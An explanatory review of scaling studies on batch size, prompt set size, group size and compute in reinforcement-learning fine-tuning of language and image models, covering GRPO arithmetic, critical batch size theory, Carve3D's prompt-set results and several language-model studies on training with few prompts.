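# Batch size, prompt set size and compute in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: what the scaling studies show

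## What is scaled in RL fine-tuning, and how the quantities are tied together

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language or image model. Developers first pre-train the model; a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They then give it tasks as prompts, let it produce its own answers, score those answers, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This requires a way to score answers, but no human-written answers for the model to copy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish two main ways of scoring. In RL from human feedback, a second model scores the answers after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check provides the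 score, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running generated code against its tests.

Anyone running RL fine-tuning has to decide how many different prompts to collect, how many answers to generate before each update to the weights, and how long to train. These decisions now involve large amounts of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), and that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. The decisions also constrain one another through simple arithmetic, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they held different quantities fixed.

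### One training round

Most of the language-model studies use some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced along with a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. A round begins when the training program draws P prompts from the prompt set. The current model then generates G complete answers to each of them, sampling at random so that the answers differ. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. The scorer gives every rollout a reward, which in RLVR is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program turns each reward into an advantage:

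advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Finally, it updates the weights. The update makes tokens more probable if their rollout had a positive advantage and less probable if it had a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next round.

Clipping limits how far repeated updates on the same rollouts can push the probability of a token. *DeepSeekMath* also restrains the update with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. Some later recipes, including Khatri and colleagues', omit this penalty. GRPO was attractive because it uses fewer computing resources than its predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself,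 to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group mean instead.

Suppose that G = 8 and two of the eight rollouts solve the problem. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero because each reward is measured relative to the group's mean. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Prompts that the model always solves or never solves therefore use eight rollouts each but contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

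All the rollouts in a group often get the same reward when the model almost always or almost never solves the prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and the G rollouts are independent, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.01. Larger groups help, though not always enough. With G = 64, the 92% falls to 53%. Training is meant to raise p, so the share of wasted groups tends to grow as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system, reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy keeps rising, so the effective number of prompts per batch keeps falling and the update gets noisier. The system therefore keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed results, which requires extra sampling.

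Dropping uniform groups without replacing them can greatly reduce the batch. In two runs in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) that did this, each round produced 1,152 rollouts, four for each of 288 prompts. In the last logged round, one run kept 432 rollouts and the other kept 240, about a fifth. These are probably unfavourable cases, because uniform results are common in groups of four, but they show that the configured batch size can be several times the number of rollouts used to update the weights.

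Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to lopsided groups, where nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four, and dividing by the smaller number produces larger values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, discusses a proposal to drop the division for this reason. It also notes the drawback that hard prompts with a few rare successes, where there may be most to learn, would then get less weight. The choice seems not to matter much in practice, since Khatri and colleagues got similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

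### Counting prompts, rollouts, rounds and passes

Let D, the prompt set size, be the number of different prompts available for training. P is the prompt batch, the number of prompts in one round; G is the group size; and P × G is the rollout batch, all the rollouts that the model generates before an update. M is the number of rounds. Two further quantities then follow:

N = P × G × M (total rollouts)

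passes = P × M / D (how many times, on average, training has used each prompt)

N is the usual measure of sampling compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, prefer it to a count of tokens because nobody can reliably predict before a run how long the model's answers will become. N is a rough measure, since a long answer takes more compute than a short one, but they found that converting their results to tokens led to similar conclusions.

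Substituting one identity into the other cancels P and gives passes = N / (G × D). For a fixed budget of rollouts, how often the model trains on each prompt therefore depends on the group size and the prompt set size, but not on the prompt batch.

Suppose a run has a set of 5,000 prompts and uses 64 of them per round, with 8 rollouts per prompt, for 1,000 rounds. It generates 64 × 8 × 1,000 = 512,000 rollouts and makes 64 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 12.8 passes through the prompt set. The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity.

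| Change | D | P | G | M | N | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 64 | 8 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 12.8 |
| Double P, keep N | 5,000 | 128 | 8 | 500 | 512,000 | 12.8 |
| Double P, keep M | 5,000 | 128 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 25.6 |
| Double G, keep N and P | 5,000 | 64 | 16 | 500 | 512,000 | 6.4 |
| Double G, keep N and M | 5,000 | 32 | 16 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 6.4 |
| Double D, keep N | 10,000 | 64 | 8 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 6.4 |
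| Double D, keep passes | 10,000 | 64 | 8 | 2,000 | 1,024,000 | 12.8 |

Doubling P is called using "a larger batch" whether N or M is held fixed, but these are different experiments. With N fixed, the model gets half as many updates, each from a less noisy gradient estimate, for the same compute. With M fixed, it gets the same number of updates but uses twice the compute and sees every prompt twice as often. If the model does better with M fixed, the larger batch may not be the reason. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reject comparisons at equal numbers of updates because the run with the larger batch has seen more samples.

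Adding prompts raises a similar difficulty, because it always changes something else as well. Doubling D on a fixed budget halves the number of passes, so any benefit could come from the new prompts or from the model having less opportunity to memorise the old ones. Keeping the number of passes constant removes that ambiguity but doubles compute. Holding both N and the number of passes fixed requires halving G, which makes uniform groups more common.

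It is not always clear whether a published batch size counts questions or outputs. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 outputs per question and reports that "the training batch size is 1024". If that figure counts outputs, each round had 16 questions and one pass took 9,000 rounds. If it counts questions, each round had 65,536 outputs and one pass took about 141 rounds. Khatri and colleagues specify that their standard batch of 768 contains 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A pass through their roughly 52,000 training prompts therefore takes nearly 1,100 rounds, and in their set-up more compute means more passes over the same prompts.

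Two more conventions affect the count. Some algorithms split the rollout batch and make an update from each part, so M rounds yield more than M updates. In one setup, Khatri and colleagues sampled 384 prompts at a time and made eight updates of 48 prompts each. Some studies also exclude discarded rollouts from N. Li and colleagues count only the responses left after removing uniform groups, which is a sensible measure of what the model learned from but understates how much the run generated.

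### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

The usual argument for a larger batch is that it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Each update moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which the training objective improves fastest. Computing the gradient exactly would require every prompt and every answer the model might give, so the program estimates it from a batch, and the estimate varies from batch to batch. Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance by B. This helps a lot when the estimate is mostly noise, but very little once the estimate points in nearly the right direction.

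McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula, with supervised learning as the main case: there each training example comes with its correct output. They define a noise scale, which in its simplest form is the variance of the gradient across single examples (summed over all the weights) divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The best improvement that one update can achieve is then

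improvement(B) = maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / B)

A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of what a noiseless update would. Averaged over a whole run, the same reasoning gives the number of updates K that the model needs to reach a chosen level of performance:

K(B) = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here K_min is the number of updates that an unlimited batch would need, and B_crit is the critical batch size, which the theory predicts to be about equal to the noise scale. Multiplying by B gives the number of examples, K_min × (B + B_crit). Say that K_min is 200 and B_crit is 1,000:

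| Batch size B | Updates to target | Examples to target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 240,000 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 400,000 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 2,200,000 |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 saves 1,000 updates and uses only 20,000 more examples. Raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 saves just 100 updates and uses 200,000 more examples. At the critical batch size, B_crit, the run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. The tradeoff changes gradually around B_crit, so it is not a hard limit. The best batch size depends on whether time or compute is scarcer.

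The formula assumes that the learning rate, the size of the step taken along the gradient, is tuned for each batch size B. In theory, the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to B when B is small and levels off near the noise scale. With Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, McCandlish and colleagues found that it grows roughly as B raised to a power between 0.5 and 1 before levelling off. Comparing batch sizes without retuning the learning rate as the batch grows therefore puts the larger batch at a disadvantage.

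Across image classifiers, image generators, a language model and game-playing agents, the simple noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, even though the original paper describes its derivation as resting on "many unfounded assumptions". The critical batch size itself ranged from 20 to the millions. It also typically grew tenfold or more within a run, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. The critical batch size therefore depends on the target performance as well as the task. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) objects to the strong assumptions behind the noise scale and proposes measuring the critical batch size directly, which takes a small amount of extra training.

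In the RL tests, the trade-off curves for seven Atari games generally followed the formula, though with more scatter. For the full five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2, the team measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations, but the runs needed to test the prediction were too expensive. The team had expected high noise scales in RL, especially where rewards are sparse or come long after the actions that earned them.

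RL fine-tuning departs from the model's assumptions in several ways. Variance falls in proportion to 1/B when examples are independent and drawn from a fixed distribution. Rollouts in one group share a prompt, so noise arises both within and between prompts, and increasing P may not reduce it as much as increasing G, or vice versa. The distribution also shifts, as McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because each update changes the language model that produces the next batch. Groups with uniform rewards make the working batch smaller than the nominal one. The most serious omission for this report is D, which does not appear in the formula. The formula describes how quickly training improves the training objective but not how well the language model performs on new prompts, which is uncertain when a run makes a dozen passes over 5,000 prompts.

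### Scaling laws in pre-training and in RL

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller or shorter training runs, that predicts the result of a larger one. The best-known examples come from pre-training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, as long as the other factors were not the bottleneck. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.95 for parameters and 0.94 for data. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

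Developers also use such fits to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) drew on more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. It tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The rule of thumb from this work, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-derives, is about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

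People who plan RL runs would like a similar rule for P, G, M and D. The first obstacle is that the model generates its own training data during RL fine-tuning, whereas a pre-training corpus is fixed before the run. What the model can learn next therefore depends on what it can already do, because prompts it never solves and prompts it has mastered both yield only uniform groups. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a tight coupling between exploration and optimisation. Because of this coupling, changing the batch size alters the data as well as the precision of the update.

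The scores also behave differently. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, and it can cover much of its range within a single run, so Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with a ceiling rather than a power law. Loss has a floor too, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of their trends flattening towards it. A reward can also rise unevenly with compute because of how the task is scored. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that gives 1 point per enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill in aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20.

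A better metric can fix some of this. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) ranked game-playing agents by how often one outscored another, as chess ratings do. They could then predict performance at up to a hundred times the compute used for fitting, which they could not do with raw scores. They still doubt that scaling laws exist for arbitrary RL environments, because the best model size did not grow steadily with compute in one of their two games.

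"Extrapolation" can mean two things in scaling studies. Pre-training laws are mostly used to predict how one model will perform from the results of smaller ones. Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that many RL curves predict the later part of a run from its beginning, with the model, prompts and recipe fixed. Studies also measure compute in different units, such as GPU-hours, arithmetic operations or rollouts, and GPU-hours depend on the software as well as the amount of training.

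## Carve3D: an image model that did worse with more prompts

*Carve3D* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find scaling laws for RL fine-tuning in image generation. It trained a model that draws an object from four sides, and varied the batch size and the number of prompts. Larger batches gave higher rewards. Adding prompts raised the reward up to a point and then lowered it, and the best result came from a set of 30 prompts.

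### Four views and a reward for consistency

Carve3D fine-tunes Instant3D, the first half of a system that turns text into 3D objects. Given a prompt, Instant3D produces one image divided into a two-by-two grid, and each quarter shows the same object from a different side. A second model uses these views to reconstruct a neural radiance field (NeRF), a 3D representation that a program can render from any angle. If the views are inconsistent, for instance in where they place an octopus's arms, the reconstruction is blurred or broken, or has stray fragments floating in space.

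Instant3D is a version of the image generator SDXL, fine-tuned on views of existing 3D models. More of this supervised training makes the views more consistent, but it also makes the images look more like the small and rather plain dataset, with less variety, texture and realism. RL fine-tuning doesn't need correct views to copy, so Xie and colleagues hoped it would improve consistency without that loss.

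Carve3D's reward tests whether the four views could belong to one solid object. A program reconstructs the NeRF, renders it from the same four camera positions, and measures how much the renderings differ from the generated views. Carve3D calls this distance multi-view reconstruction consistency (MRC). A lower MRC means the views are more consistent, so the reward is the negative of the MRC. Carve3D checked the metric on consistent views of a known 3D model, and the MRC rose steadily as a larger patch of one view was repainted.

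Under the first version of the measure, the model could raise its reward by shrinking the object, because most of each image is white background, which always matches. With longer training, it would have drawn nothing but background. Xie and colleagues fixed this by comparing only the square that encloses the object.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model such as Instant3D starts from random noise and removes it step by step, in this case over 100 steps. Xie and colleagues built on DDPO, an algorithm that Black and colleagues published earlier in 2023, which treats each step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that the model samples next. The model receives a reward only after the last step. It samples each action from a Gaussian distribution whose mean it predicts, so the action's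 probability is easy to calculate, as it is for a language model's tokens. A rollout is one complete denoising run, which produces a grid of four views.

The gradient is the average over rollouts of

A × Σ ∇ log p(next image | current image, step, prompt), with A = (reward − μ) / σ

The sum is over the denoising steps, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the last 76 rewards Carve3D recorded for that prompt. GRPO uses only the rewards from the current round.

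DDPO has two versions. One makes several updates from each batch and uses importance sampling, which reweights the rollouts to correct for changes in the model since it generated them. The other, the plain policy gradient (REINFORCE), makes one update and discards the batch. Black and colleagues preferred importance sampling because it learned more from each sample. On the Carve3D task, two of four importance-sampled runs failed, while all four plain runs improved steadily and about as efficiently as importance sampling. Xie and colleagues suggest that stability matters more when the reward is hard to optimise and the model is large enough to need few updates.

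*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking. When Stable Diffusion 2 was trained to give objects the right colours, importance-sampled DDPO scored 0.68 on unseen prompts and plain REINFORCE scored 0.64, averaged over three runs. The gaps for shape and texture were similar. Batch size may explain the disagreement, because REINFORCE has noisy gradients and Gupta and colleagues used a batch of 4 on each of eight GPUs, compared with a total of 768 in Carve3D.

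In the plain version, each round of sampling leads to exactly one update. Xie and colleagues call each round an "epoch", so their 50 epochs are 50 updates (M = 50), not 50 passes through the prompts.

### The grid of batch sizes and prompt sets

The scaling experiment tested combinations of rollout batch size and prompt set size and compared the rewards at epoch 50. With the best prompt set size for each batch size, larger batches gave smoothly increasing rewards and steadier training curves. The best number of prompts grew with the batch size, and adding prompts beyond that number lowered the reward. The highest reward came from 768 rollouts and 30 prompts. Training on just 10 prompts was enough to improve results on test prompts, which was surprising at the time, but language-model studies have since found similar results.

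Xie and colleagues used that setting for their final model, which trained for 55 epochs in 16.5 hours on 48 GPUs. They tested it on a standard set of a little over 400 prompts, with four outputs for each.

| Model | Mean MRC on test prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Instant3D, 10,000 supervised steps (the base model) | 0.0892 |
| Instant3D, 20,000 supervised steps | 0.0795 |
| Instant3D, 100,000 supervised steps | 0.0685 |
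| Base model after Carve3D training | 0.0606 |

RL fine-tuning cut the distance by 32%, while extending supervised training tenfold cut it by 23%. The comparison favours Carve3D because it was trained on MRC, but a small user study also found the fine-tuned model more consistent. Fifteen people compared outputs for 20 unseen prompts and judged it more consistent in 68% of cases. They were evenly split on which model followed the prompt better.

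The test set influenced the choice of training prompts, however. Xie and colleagues ranked the test prompts by the base model's reward and asked ChatGPT to describe what the low-scoring ones had in common. ChatGPT then wrote 100 new prompts of each of two kinds, and the researchers kept those with the lowest rewards. The 30 training prompts were therefore new, but they targeted the kinds of test prompts on which the base model had scored poorly.

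### Compute or batch size?

In the first result, which Xie and colleagues present as a scaling law for compute, every run made 50 updates, so compute rose only because the batch size did. By epoch 50, a run with a batch size of 384 has used 19,200 rollouts and one with 768 has used 38,400. With 38,400 rollouts, the smaller batch could have made 100 updates, and the grid does not show which would have done better. The reward was still rising with further epochs, so the extra updates would probably have closed at least part of the gap.

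However, the larger batches might have done better with a retuned learning rate. Carve3D's final setup used a fixed rate of 0.0003, and the paper doesn't mention retuning it across the grid. In language models, Li and colleagues found that failing to scale the learning rate with batch size slows learning per sample at larger batches.

There was also a practical case for larger batches. Training for more epochs raised the reward but also degraded the images, which the reward did not measure. If adding rollouts to each update degrades the images less than adding updates does, a larger batch is the better use of compute. That seems plausible, but a comparison at a fixed number of epochs cannot establish it.

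### Why more prompts might lower the reward

Xie and colleagues do not explain the downturn. One possible mechanism is that a larger prompt set leaves fewer images for estimating each prompt's mean and standard deviation. With 768 rollouts and 30 prompts, each prompt gets 768 / 30 = 25.6 images per round on average. The table compares this with 10 prompts and, as an illustration, 100.

| Prompts | Images per prompt per round | Rounds needed to collect 76 rewards | Images per prompt in 50 rounds |
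|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.8 | 1.0 | 3,840 |
| 30 | 25.6 | 3.0 | 1,280 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 384 |

With 100 prompts, a record of 76 rewards goes back ten rounds, a fifth of the whole run, and many of those rewards come from an older and worse model. Shortening the record to three rounds would keep it current but leave only about 23 rewards, making the estimates noisier. Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that stale records do harm. In a small experiment on image aesthetics, they replaced DDPO's running mean with the mean reward of the other images just generated for the same prompt. This led to a higher reward, and the gap widened as training went on. They suggest that the running mean did worse because old rewards stop reflecting the current model.

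This mechanism would also explain why the best number of prompts grows with the batch size. If each prompt needs about 25 images per round, a batch of 384 images is enough for 15 prompts and a batch of 768 is enough for 30.

But a rough calculation suggests that the effect is too small to explain much at the largest batch. If the mean comes from only the 7.7 images of the current round, its standard error is 1/√7.7, or 0.36 standard deviations. If that error is independent of the images the model is learning from, it adds 0.36² = 0.13 to the variance of the advantages, which makes the gradient about as noisy as if the batch had shrunk from 768 to 680. Errors in the standard deviation add somewhat more noise. The problem becomes serious only when a prompt gets two or three images, as could happen with small batches.

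The choice of prompts may explain the downturn more simply. Xie and colleagues selected the prompts with the lowest rewards because the base model already did nearly as well as possible on some others. If they built the sets in the grid the same way, each larger set added easier prompts, on which the model had less room to improve, and the downturn reflects how easy the extra prompts were more than how many there were. Drawing the sets at random from one pool would separate the effect of number from the effect of difficulty.

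The downturn might also disappear with longer training, since runs with larger prompt sets may learn more slowly and overtake the others later. By epoch 50, a run with 100 prompts had generated less than a third as many images per prompt as a run with 30, and the curves were still rising. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), another early study of RL for image models, reports that training on many prompts at once takes longer and needs more tuning.

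It is also unclear how firmly the data support a downturn. Xie and colleagues specify four seeds for their comparison of algorithms but no number for the grid. They do not say how large the drop was, and they discuss only set sizes of 10 and 30. Repeats would have taken a lot of compute, since 50 epochs at the largest batch took about 720 GPU-hours. The plain policy gradient varied little between seeds, which makes single runs more trustworthy, but the curves were least stable at small batch sizes. The downturn is best treated as an observation about one task at one early point in training.

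### KL divergence and early stopping

As training continued, the images lost texture and variety and began to depart from their prompts, a case of over-optimising a reward. Xie and colleagues found that this damage correlated more closely with the KL divergence from the base model than with the number of updates. In their example, a pug was missing its body at epoch 30, when the divergence was high. At epochs 15 and 45, the divergence was lower and the pictures matched their prompts better.

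To limit the KL divergence, Carve3D subtracted a KL term from the advantage. This term was normalised per prompt, like the reward, and had a fifth of the reward's weight. Carve3D also stopped training once the divergence reached a threshold chosen by looking at the images. In an ablation, the penalty slowed the growth in divergence without slowing the growth in reward.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows the value of such a penalty in Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to flow-matching models, a newer kind of image generator that also starts from noise. The paper compares two released models, one trained with a KL penalty and one without. Their average scores were almost the same, but the model without the penalty gave every image the same pale background. Its success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten of 553 test prompts, while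 the other model's fell that much on one prompt.

Carve3D ranks the settings in its grid by reward alone. Some of the models trained with the higher-scoring settings may have drifted further from the base model by epoch 50, so a comparison at equal KL divergence could rank the settings differently.

### Later image studies

No image-model study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated the grid of batch sizes and prompt sets. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of Carve3D's authors, restates the result in nearly the same words but does not replicate it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO and sorts them under 16 headings, such as reward design, sampling efficiency and video generation. None of the headings concerns how results scale with the batch or the prompt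 set.

Several studies vary one of the quantities or use prompt sets of different sizes. Fan and colleagues trained mostly on a single prompt at a time, but also ran experiments with 104 and 183 prompts. The score from a model of human preferences rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 with 183. The two sets came from different sources and each run was scored on its own training prompts, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of set size. For these runs they also trained a separate network to estimate expected rewards, which avoids the need for many images of each prompt.

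In the clearest test of prompt set size, more prompts gave better results. *Lens* (2026), which describes an image generator from Microsoft, compares training on all 8,406 of its RL prompts with training on a half and a quarter of them. Each run made 180 updates, with 48 prompts per round and 24 images per prompt. Scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, were 0.916 for the quarter, 0.920 for the half and 0.930 for the full set. The gains are small, but the runs used equal compute, enough to go through the full set about once or the quarter about four times.

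The *Lens* result does not directly contradict Carve3D. Even the quarter set had about 2,100 prompts, and *Lens* generated 24 images for each prompt drawn, regardless of the set's size. In Carve3D, enlarging the set reduced the number of images per prompt. The *Lens* result fits the explanation that this reduction caused the downturn, but it fits the other explanations too.

Evidence on how many images a prompt needs is mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that the colour score rose from 0.68 with two images per prompt to 0.75 with three and 0.79 with four. They held the number of prompts fixed, so the run with four images per prompt also generated twice as many images in total as the run with two. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that two can be enough for an algorithm that learns from the difference between a pair of images.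 Spreading the images over more prompts, with two for each, raised the algorithm's best prompt-alignment score slightly, from 83.95 to 84.25.

Returns from larger groups also seem to diminish. In *Pave-GRPO* (2026), doubling Flow-GRPO's group size nearly doubled the time per update and added at most 0.12 to a human-preference score of about 14. *Expand and Prune* (2025) tests a method that uses less compute by starting many images per prompt but keeping only eight. Raising the starting number from 32 to 48 increased its preference score from 0.386 to 0.391, and raising it further to 64 increased the score only to 0.393.

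Newer methods also choose prompts differently from Carve3D. *AdaGRPO* (2026) selects prompts of moderate difficulty for the current model during training, which adds about 20% to the time per round. Carve3D chose the prompts with the lowest rewards once, before training. Its reward is continuous, so two poor sets of views can receive different rewards, and hard prompts still provide a signal.

Carve3D's other surprising result, that training on 30 prompts generalised to hundreds, has held up better. Flow-GRPO's released model trained on 33,199 distinct prompts, but Zhang and Liu point out that only 160 of them asked for a particular number of objects. These 160 supplied 29% of the training samples, and the success rate on unseen counting prompts rose from 55% to 94%. The base model could already solve nearly all of these unseen prompts within 32 attempts, so training mainly had to make an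 existing ability reliable. The same may be true of Instant3D, which already produced nearly consistent views for some prompts.

Zhang and Liu also trained a model, in a single run, to place two objects in a requested arrangement. After 78,000 images, it succeeded 53% of the time on test prompts whose objects had appeared in training, up from 17%. It did equally well on the fifty of these prompts it had seen in training and the nine it had not. It reached only 40% when both objects were new, so the range of objects in the training prompts mattered in that run.

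## Training language models on few prompts many times

Carve3D's best result came from 30 prompts. Language models have learned from even fewer, including, in one study, a single mathematics problem repeated more than 200,000 times. The harm from using a small prompt set, if any, depends partly on whether the comparison between set sizes fixes the number of updates or the number of passes through the set.

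### Repeating a subset of the problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with GRPO on mathematics problems, holding the number of updates fixed. Each run went through a random subset of the problems repeatedly until it had processed a set total, counting repeats. With a total of 50,000, for example, one pass needs 50,000 different problems, 25 passes need 2,000, and 100 passes need 500.

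The error rate on new problems was about the same for any number of passes up to 25, but at 100 passes the model showed clear signs of overfitting. Tan and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the number of updates and much less on the number of different prompts. Because the subset shrinks as the passes increase, the experiment can't show whether the overfitting came from too much repetition or from too few problems.

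The order of the problems complicates the comparison. Tan and colleagues sorted each run's subset from easy to hard and kept that order on every pass. A run with one pass therefore went from easy to hard once, while a run with 25 passes returned to the easy problems 24 times. Returning to easy problems can itself help. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on optimisation puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Going through the easy-to-hard sequence several times, with new puzzles each time, led to 93% valid solutions, compared with 73% for going through it once. Cycling may likewise have hidden some of the harm from repetition in Tan and colleagues' runs.

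Tan and colleagues also fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Write S for model size and X for either compute or the amount of training data. The share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong then follows

log(error) = −k(S) × log(X) + E(S), with k(S) = K_max / (1 + S₀ / S)

E(S) sets the height of the line and k(S), the learning efficiency, sets its slope. Efficiency grows with model size, reaching half of K_max at size S₀ and levelling off towards K_max. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, one fit with data as X gives K_max = 0.163 and S₀ = 17 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply.

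| Model size | k(S) | Cut in error from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.013 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3% |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7% |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 9% |

This fit used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and its prediction for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched the actual run. The formula also fits Llama 3 models, with a lower K_max of about 0.09.

In this formula, more data also means more updates. Tan and colleagues treat compute as proportional to model size times data, which is why the slopes for compute and data are nearly equal. The formula therefore doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts. Given the result of the reuse experiment, it probably reflects the benefit of longer training more than the benefit of new prompts.

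Another test varied the group size on 7-billion-parameter models, using 4, 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. For the same number of prompts, groups of 32 gave the lowest error but needed eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. When compute was held equal, small groups did better at low compute and large groups did better at high compute.

### When more prompts lowered accuracy

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, also fixed the number of updates, but their runs were far smaller, and larger prompt sets sometimes gave worse results. They trained Qwen3-4B using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used programs to generate three families of problems, which involved counting integers that meet given conditions, solving puzzles about graphs (networks of nodes and links), and tracking objects that move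 and turn on a grid.

Ten existing models attempted every problem, and their success rates determined its difficulty. The easy training sets contained only problems that at least two-thirds of the models had solved. The mixed sets had roughly equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. All the test sets were mixed. Training lasted 300 updates for counting and graph problems and 1,000 for spatial problems. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

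| Problems and training set | Before training | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On counting problems, going from 100 to 500 mixed prompts cut accuracy from 44.2% to 35.5%. (The paper's text gives 50.0% and 40.0% for these runs, a drop of similar size.) On spatial problems, 200 and 500 mixed prompts both did slightly worse than 100. On graph problems, more mixed prompts helped.

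Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once. With 200 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the differences among the mixed spatial runs mean little. The 8.7-point drop in counting is harder to dismiss, but it is still less than twice the standard error of a difference between two independent results, and that standard error doesn't include the variation between training runs.

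Bauer and colleagues conjecture that, when compute is limited, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of prompts increases. They note that validation reward in the mixed counting runs was still rising when training stopped.

A fixed number of updates can produce this shape even if no prompt is harmful. Suppose the gain on new problems is the product of two factors. One is how much the model learns from each prompt, say 1 − e^(−passes/5), which grows with repetition. The other is how well that learning carries over to new problems, say D / (D + 100), which grows with the number of prompts, D. These formulas are invented for illustration. The table compares a budget of 2,400 prompt uses (300 updates with eight prompts each) with a budget of 4,800.

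| Prompts (D) | Passes, 2,400 uses | Gain | Passes, 4,800 uses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 0.50 | 48 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 12 | 0.61 | 24 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 4.8 | 0.56 |

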